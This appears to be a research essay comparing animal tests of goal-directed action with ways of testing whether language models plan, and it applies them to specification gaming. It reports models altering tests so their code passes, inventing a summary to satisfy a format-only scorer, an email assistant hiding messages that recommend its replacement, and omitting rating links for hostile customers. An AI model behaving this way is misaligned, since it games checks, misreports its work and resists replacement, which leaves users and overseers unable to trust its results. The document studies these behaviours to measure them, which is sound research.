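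A model may score lower on disguised problems partly because it misreads them, much as a person who can add well would make mistakes if every digit had a new symbol. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had been recalling answers. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the predicates in Blocksworld, which are the terms that describe a situation. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model still always offered a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the situation, which may be a sign of misreading.

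*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) tested models on planning problems with names chosen to cause failures. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of the problems in one such test, but 98% when told to translate the names back into meaningful ones. The higher score doesn't show whether the model reasoned or remembered, because the translation restored the familiar terms that the renaming had removed to test this.

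Even a perfect score on problems with disguised names would test only one kind of novelty. GADAR never receives names, so changing them cannot affect it, yet it still fails most problems in unseen domains. Success also doesn't show how a model found its plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a method that works for any number of blocks and any names with hardly any comparison of plans.

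### Generality or wide coverage?

How well a system generalizes is a better guide to its future behaviour than whether it is labelled a "planner". Someone who wants to use a chess network for Chess960 learns more from its Chess960 results than from knowing whether it looks ahead. Generality also comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it separately for new problem sizes, goals, rules and domains.

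Breadth of competence works less well as a definition of planning. The Sokoban networks plan, but only in one game. Broad training can also let a compiled policy handle many situations without planning, even if it can't solve every possible one.

To tell whether a policy has learned a general method or just covers many domains, researchers would have to control how unfamiliar the test problems are. They could generate thousands of artificial planning domains and train policies on 10, 100 and 1,000 of them, with the same total number of examples each time. They would test every policy on new domains of equal difficulty and record how closely each one resembles the nearest training domain. If a policy just has wide coverage, it should succeed less often as that resemblance decreases, and training on more domains should help mainly by making close matches more common. A policy with a general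 method should do about as well in the least familiar domains as in the most familiar ones.

GADAR's drop from 58.3% to 22.6% on unseen domains suggests that it still depends heavily on having seen a domain before. But it was trained on only seven domains, and nobody has matched the unseen domains to those seven for difficulty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

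## Whether behaviour follows a change in goals or consequences

GADAR's failures are hard to interpret because an unseen domain differs from familiar ones in many ways at once. A narrower test keeps the problem familiar and changes only what an outcome is worth or what an action leads to. A system that chose its action for its consequences should act differently after such a change, without retraining. This property, counterfactual sensitivity, is the other obvious candidate to replace the old contrast between planning and shortcuts.

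### How psychologists test animals

Psychologists have long used such tests to separate goal-directed actions from habits, and *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the two standard ones. In *outcome devaluation*, an animal learns to earn two rewards with different actions, for example pressing a lever for food pellets and pulling a chain for a sugar solution. The experimenters then make one reward less attractive, perhaps by letting the animal eat as many pellets as it wants. If the animal pressed the lever to get pellets, it should now press less but keep pulling the chain.

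The experimenters give no rewards during the final test, so the animal can't learn from a disappointing result and has to rely on what it already knows. The chain is a control for a general loss of energy or appetite, which would reduce both actions.

*Contingency degradation* instead changes the link between an action and its outcome. The experimenters start delivering pellets whether or not the animal presses the lever, and an animal that keeps track of what pressing achieves will press less. In a harsher version, called an omission schedule, pressing cancels a reward that would otherwise have come.

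Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, use these tests to decide when an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires. They require experimental evidence that the action depends on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. In one of their examples, a pigeon had learned that a small light signalled food, and so pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the light signalled food again, and the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food once more. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Its return to pecking is hard to explain as a reasonable belief that pecking works, because it came after trials on which *not* pecking had brought food. This counts against critics' suggestion that an animal might keep a false belief in its action because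 it still gets food some of the time.

Heyes and Dickinson add that an animal's ordinary behaviour is poor evidence of thought, because evolution makes even unthinking behaviour look rational in the circumstances that shaped it. Researchers have to see what the animal does when its actions no longer have their usual consequences. Training shapes a network in much the same way, so its behaviour under training conditions is also poor evidence.

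The amount of training is a poor guide to whether a system's behaviour will follow a change in goals or consequences. Actions are usually thought to begin as goal-directed and become habits with enough repetition. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, summarize research in which extensive training, under the right conditions, left animals insensitive to devaluation. But when rats had to press a certain number of times for each reward, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control lasted through long training and even appeared to grow. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to make people more habitual through repetition.

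### One choice and two changes

Suppose an agent at a junction can go left through room A to box X, which is worth 4, or right through room B to box Y, which is worth 2. It has made the trip many times and now always goes left. The experimenters make one of two changes, starting from this arrangement each time:

- *Emptied box*: they place the agent at the boxes, where it finds that X is now worth 0.
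- *Swapped rooms*: they place the agent in the rooms, where it finds that A now leads to Y and B leads to X. The boxes are worth what they were before.

They then return the agent to the junction, which it hasn't visited since the change. It should go right in both cases. Going right earns it 2 instead of 0 if the box was emptied, and 4 instead of 2 if the rooms were swapped.

An agent with stored action values remembers only that left was worth 4 and right was worth 2. It didn't choose between left and right while learning at the boxes or in the rooms, so both values stay the same and it goes left both times.

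Another agent stores where each choice ends up. This is a *successor representation*, a record of how often the agent can expect to visit each later place. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula for starting places, and for a choice c it becomes

M(c, s) = average of [ sum over t of γ^t × (1 if the agent is at s after t steps, otherwise 0) ]

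Here γ discounts later visits, and the value of a choice is the sum over all places of M(c, s) × R(s), where R(s) is what the place is worth. With no discounting (γ = 1), the agent calculates

left: 1 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 4

right: 0 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 2

After the box is emptied, the 4 becomes 0, so left is worth 0 and the agent correctly goes right. After the rooms are swapped, its stored entries still have left ending at X, because it updates them only by travelling from the junction. It therefore still values left at 4 and right at 2, and goes left.

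A run-time planner stores single steps, such as "left leads to A" and "A leads to X", and links them together when it has to choose. When the rooms are swapped, it works out that left leads through A to Y, which is worth 2, and right leads through B to X, which is worth 4, so it goes right. It also chooses correctly when the box is emptied.

A trained policy can pass the emptied-box test without any of this. If its input includes what each box is worth, and it has trained on thousands of trips in which those amounts varied, it may learn to go left whenever X is worth more than Y. This rule gives the right answer as soon as the policy is told what X is now worth, but it works only while the left route still leads to X.

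| Agent | Emptied box | Swapped rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Left, gets 0 | Left, gets 2 |
| Successor representation | Right, gets 2 | Left, gets 2 |
| Policy with box values as an input | Right, gets 2 | Left, gets 2 |
| Run-time planner | Right, gets 2 | Right, gets 4 |

An engineer could add the layout as an input too and train the policy on both layouts. The policy would need a rule for only four cases (either box may be worth more, in either layout), so passing both tests in such a small world doesn't prove that an agent searches. With ten rooms that each lead to a different one of ten boxes, there are 3,628,800 layouts. A policy that works in layouts it never trained on must have learned something more general about how rooms lead to boxes.

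Failing the test also doesn't prove that an agent acted from habit. The agent with the successor representation goes left because its outdated representation has left ending at X, so it does plan.

### What people do

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people versions of both tests. In one experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of three images that ended in rewards. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, in which the researchers had swapped either the rewards or the connections leading to them. Finally, they rated their preferences for the starting images.

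Participants adjusted their preferences more after the rewards changed than after the connections changed, and they took longer to answer after the connections changed. A pure planner would have adjusted equally well to both changes, and someone relying on stored action values would have adjusted to neither. A successor representation alone doesn't explain why participants partly adapted to the new connections. A mixture of the successor representation and planning fitted best.

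A further experiment tested whether people just find connections harder to learn than rewards. Participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle, and then a reward changed so that the best route changed too. Suppose room B has a second door to a box Z, worth 1, which the agent always passes over in favour of Y. The agent is then placed in room B and discovers that Z is now worth 10. Only a reward has changed, but the agent's successor representation still has going right end at Y, so the agent values going right at 2 and goes left. Participants had about as much trouble with this kind of change as with changed connections, and more than with an ordinary change in rewards. The difficulty therefore seems to come from outdated expectations about where a choice ends, as the successor representation predicts.

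### Habits that imitate planning

Tests like these yield only a few answers from each participant. The *two-step task*, popular in neuroscience, collects hundreds of choices from the same person, and researchers look for signs of planning in how each result affects the next choice. The participant first chooses to go left or right. Left usually leads to room A and right to room B, but 30% of the time the participant ends up in the other room. Each room offers two further choices, whose chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

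Suppose going right usually leads to room B, but someone goes left, lands in room B by chance, and gets a reward there. A simple habit learner will tend to go left again, because going left came before the reward. A planner will tend to go right, because that is the usual way to room B. Researchers therefore treat this kind of switch as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues simulated agents on the task and found that planning had little benefit. The planner and the simple habit learner both earned rewards on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations with a similar result. Akam and colleagues then simplified the task so that planning would be worthwhile, especially for animals. Each choice now led to its usual room 80% of the time. One room gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two rates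 swapped every 50 trials. The planner earned rewards on 65% of trials and the simple habit learner on 59%.

But these changes also made planning easier to imitate. Consider an agent that only follows this table:

| Last result | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in room A | Left |
| Reward in room B | Right |
| No reward in room A | Right |
| No reward in room B | Left |

After an accidental reward in room B, this agent goes right, as a planner would, but without representing where that choice leads. It also does well, getting a reward on about 61% of trials, or slightly less counting those just after the rates change places. The result in either room correctly indicates the better room 80% of the time, so the agent makes the better choice 80% of the time. That choice is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the worse one with probability 32%. Akam and colleagues found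 that an agent could learn this table by ordinary trial and error.

Researchers can detect this habit because only the last result affects the next choice. Another simulated agent was much harder to detect. It used all its recent rewards to estimate which room was currently better, then went left for A or right for B. If it initially considered both rooms equally likely to be better and then got two rewards in a row in room A, it would put the chance that A was better at 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. It earned as much as the planner and behaved very similarly. Detailed statistical fitting could tell the two apart, but it used 100,000 simulated trials per agent, far more than a typical experiment provides.

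Such habits probably don't explain most published results on people. Participants usually hear how the task works beforehand and complete only about 200 trials, which gives them little chance to learn the pattern. After much more practice, though, people keep making planner-like choices even while doing a demanding second task. Akam and colleagues suggest that such a habit may be producing these choices by then. They also think planning and habit are better seen as ends of a spectrum.

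They propose occasionally reversing which room each choice usually leads to, as in the swapped-rooms test. After a reversal, a reward in room A no longer means that the agent should go left, so the fixed rules fail, while a planner only has to relearn which choice leads where. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that used such reversals. A more complicated habit could still succeed by tracking where each choice had recently led, so the reversals make planning harder to imitate but not impossible.

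### Models that game their scorers

Specification gaming raises the same problem, since an exploit that looks aimed at the score may come from a rule the model learned in training. METR's 2025 report on o3 and other models and a 2025 chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research showed that reasoning models do game their tasks. To learn why, we also need to know what the models do when conditions change.

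One test is to tell a model not to game a task and see whether it stops. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* describes scenarios adapted from Palisade's chess task and METR's research tasks. Of the five models tested, o3 gamed the tasks by far the most, often even when the instructions forbade it. This could be a habit that runs regardless of what the user wants, but the result fits equally well with a model that works out how to get the score and gives the user's wishes little weight.

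In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied the conditions more systematically. They altered the automatic tests in existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description, and told the models to follow the description. A program could therefore pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures gaming. Some tasks were short, self-contained problems, and others were repairs to large software projects.

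| What the researchers changed | Model | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
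| Option to stop and ask for human help, large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The drop from 92% to 1% rules out a habit that ignores instructions, at least for GPT-5 on short problems. But the strictest instructions told the model to look for faulty tests, stop if it found any, and not tailor its program to them. A model trained to follow instructions could comply without considering what gaming would achieve, much as the policy with box values as an input passes the emptied-box test. Leaving out the request to pass all the tests, a milder change, had little effect, and both GPT-5 and o3 still gamed more than 85% of the short problems. But this omission doesn't devalue the score, since a programmer given tests would normally assume that they matter.

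Letting the models stop and ask for help greatly reduced gaming by the two OpenAI models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models may therefore have gamed partly because they had no acceptable alternative. However, asking for help ended the attempt immediately, so a model that asked early had no later chance to game.

Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. Hiding them brought successful gaming close to zero, but this reveals little about motives, since a model can hardly tailor a program to tests it can't see. Making them read-only is more informative because it blocked one exploit and left others available, so a model determined to pass should look for another way. Claude Opus 4.1 had mostly gamed by changing the tests, and its rate fell particularly sharply, so it apparently didn't make up for this with other exploits. But the researchers undid any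 changes to the tests before scoring, and their measure counts only programs that pass, so a model that kept trying to change the tests would look as if it had stopped. A contingency test would have to count attempts as well.

### When the consequences differ

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested mostly 2025 models in eight settings, five of which didn't involve programming. All the frontier models gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least.

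Two of the settings come close to varying the exploit's consequences. In one, the model is an email assistant that decides which messages the user should read. A colleague writes to recommend a better assistant, either for the workplace chat program Slack or for email, and only the email assistant would replace the model. The gaming rate is how much more often the model tells the user to ignore it when the message recommends an email assistant than when it recommends a Slack assistant. In the other setting, a customer-service model must send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones.

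The email comparison is cleaner. In the other comparison, a model might leave out the link for an angry customer because the conversation ended badly, not because it expected a poor rating. Both measures count negative differences as zero, which slightly inflates low scores. For example, if a model ignores half of all such messages regardless of which assistant the user replaces, chance alone would give it an average gaming rate of about 3% with 100 runs of each version.

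Other comparisons varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning might reduce gaming if gaming is a reflex that a model can reconsider, but should increase it if gaming depends on working out what the scorer will accept. All six models gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, so neither explanation covers every case. Even within one setting, where a salesperson could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, more reasoning reduced gaming by the Claude models and increased it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

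Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed more than the one before it, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, gaming roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by 43% in the others. Because the training included many programming problems, this fits the view that it had reinforced particular exploits. The smaller rise elsewhere suggests a more general change, perhaps a greater readiness to think about how to score well. Some of the earlier models were also too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from reinforced exploits and how much from general styles of reasoning.

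Telling models not to use the specific exploit in each setting almost eliminated invalid sales but did much less in the programming settings. Allowing models to skip an impossible task worked very well when the task was to summarize a missing article, but less well for programming. A model's sensitivity to such changes therefore depends on the task, so we can't predict from one good result how it will behave elsewhere.

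### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable test of foresight than changing its circumstances. In one run of the missing-article task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an empty file where the article should have been. It then read the scoring code, saw that the code checked only the format of answers, and invented a summary in that format. This looks like foresight, but a model may write an explanation that had no effect on what it did, or act on a consideration that it never writes down. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned such features of the task more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether the models thought about them more or only wrote down more of their thinking. For most of the leading models, they had only summaries of the reasoning or none at all.

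Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when models could use a clue only by reasoning in writing, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect the clue. An exploit that takes several steps to work out should therefore usually appear in the written reasoning. A familiar exploit may not, because a model can carry it out without working it out first. A log that shows no scheming is consistent with both habit and planning simple enough to happen inside the network.

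In the missing-article case, a better check would be to run the same task with scoring code that rejects invented summaries. If the model reads the code and still invents a summary, the written explanation probably didn't cause it to do so.

### Why a result can mislead

A subject may fail a test because it doesn't know about the change. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that had learned to work for a sugar solution while hungry. Making them thirsty changed how hard they worked for it only if they had already drunk the solution while thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues similarly found, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever-pressing unless they had eaten the pellets in that state before. An experimenter who didn't know this would have called the pressing a habit.

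Experiments on people have similar problems. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that when researchers don't reduce an outcome's value enough, they mistake goal-directed actions for habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error, in which the test missed habits it was meant to reveal. With a language model, researchers can at least ask a separate copy what an exploit would now achieve. If the copy can't answer correctly, continued gaming is weak evidence about foresight.

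Passing the test is also ambiguous, because a subject can rehearse beforehand and update its stored values. Suppose the agent with stored action values also remembers the single steps, and after discovering the swapped rooms it imagines the trips. If each imagined trip moves a stored value halfway to the result, two trips in each direction take left from 4 to 3 to 2.5 and right from 2 to 3 to 3.5. Back at the junction, the agent correctly goes right just by looking up the larger value, because it worked out the consequences before it had to choose. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) argue in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* that this kind of replay supports planning in people. A language model whose parameters stay fixed during use can't rehearse this way, so it has to take the change into account while it works on the task.

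Developers can also train a policy to pass any test they know about. A model trained on many tasks with contradictory tests might learn to stop and report every contradiction, but still game scorers with other flaws. It might also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but point out that a model can notice this without writing it down.

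### An experiment with two scores

The most informative experiment would combine both kinds of change. It would use two exploits, for the same reason that psychologists use a lever and a chain. Researchers would choose a model that reliably games a task with separate speed and accuracy scores by altering one file that determines the speed score and another that determines the accuracy score. They would run the task in a sealed environment and make each alteration use up a little of the model's limited working time, so that a useless alteration would leave it with less time and no benefit. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes a similar arrangement for people, in which participants learned that one type of coin could no longer earn them money, while each response still cost them a cent.

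The model is then given a notice that the speed score no longer counts. In half the runs, the documentation also shows that the two files have swapped roles. Neither text mentions cheating or includes a request to change behaviour. The model gets no scores during the test, and the researchers count attempted alterations whether or not they work.

| Basis of the gaming | Speed no longer counts | Speed no longer counts and the files have exchanged roles |
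|---|---|---|
| A habit of altering both files | Alters both | Alters both |
| A stored link between each file and its score | Alters the accuracy file | Alters the former accuracy file, which no longer helps |
| Working out what each file does now | Alters the accuracy file | Alters the former speed file |
| Gaming, but with more caution after any notice | Alters both less often | Alters both less often |

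Of the two people who disagreed about the log of the copied answer, the one who credited the model with foresight should expect it to alter only the former speed file when the roles change. The one who thought the model had learned a trick in training should expect it to alter both files.

The experiment would need several controls. Researchers should check that separate copies of the model can identify which file affects which score, since a failure to adjust could otherwise mean that the model missed the change. Some runs should include notices of the same length that change nothing relevant, to measure how much any notice makes the model cautious. The researchers should write the notices after training has ended and vary their form, so that the model can't have learned a response to them. Running each test with and without written reasoning would show whether the adjustment depends on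 it.

Running the same test on copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning could show whether habit replaces foresight. An early copy might alter only the useful file, while a later one might alter both because doing so had been rewarded so often. The researchers could also add steps between the files and the scores. For example, one file could set a value that a second program reads, and that program's output could affect a third. If the model still picks the right file when there are four or five unfamiliar steps, it is probably not relying on a stored response to the notice. The test would not show whether the model pursued the score for its own sake or took it as a sign of what the user wanted, since both motives would lead it to the same file.
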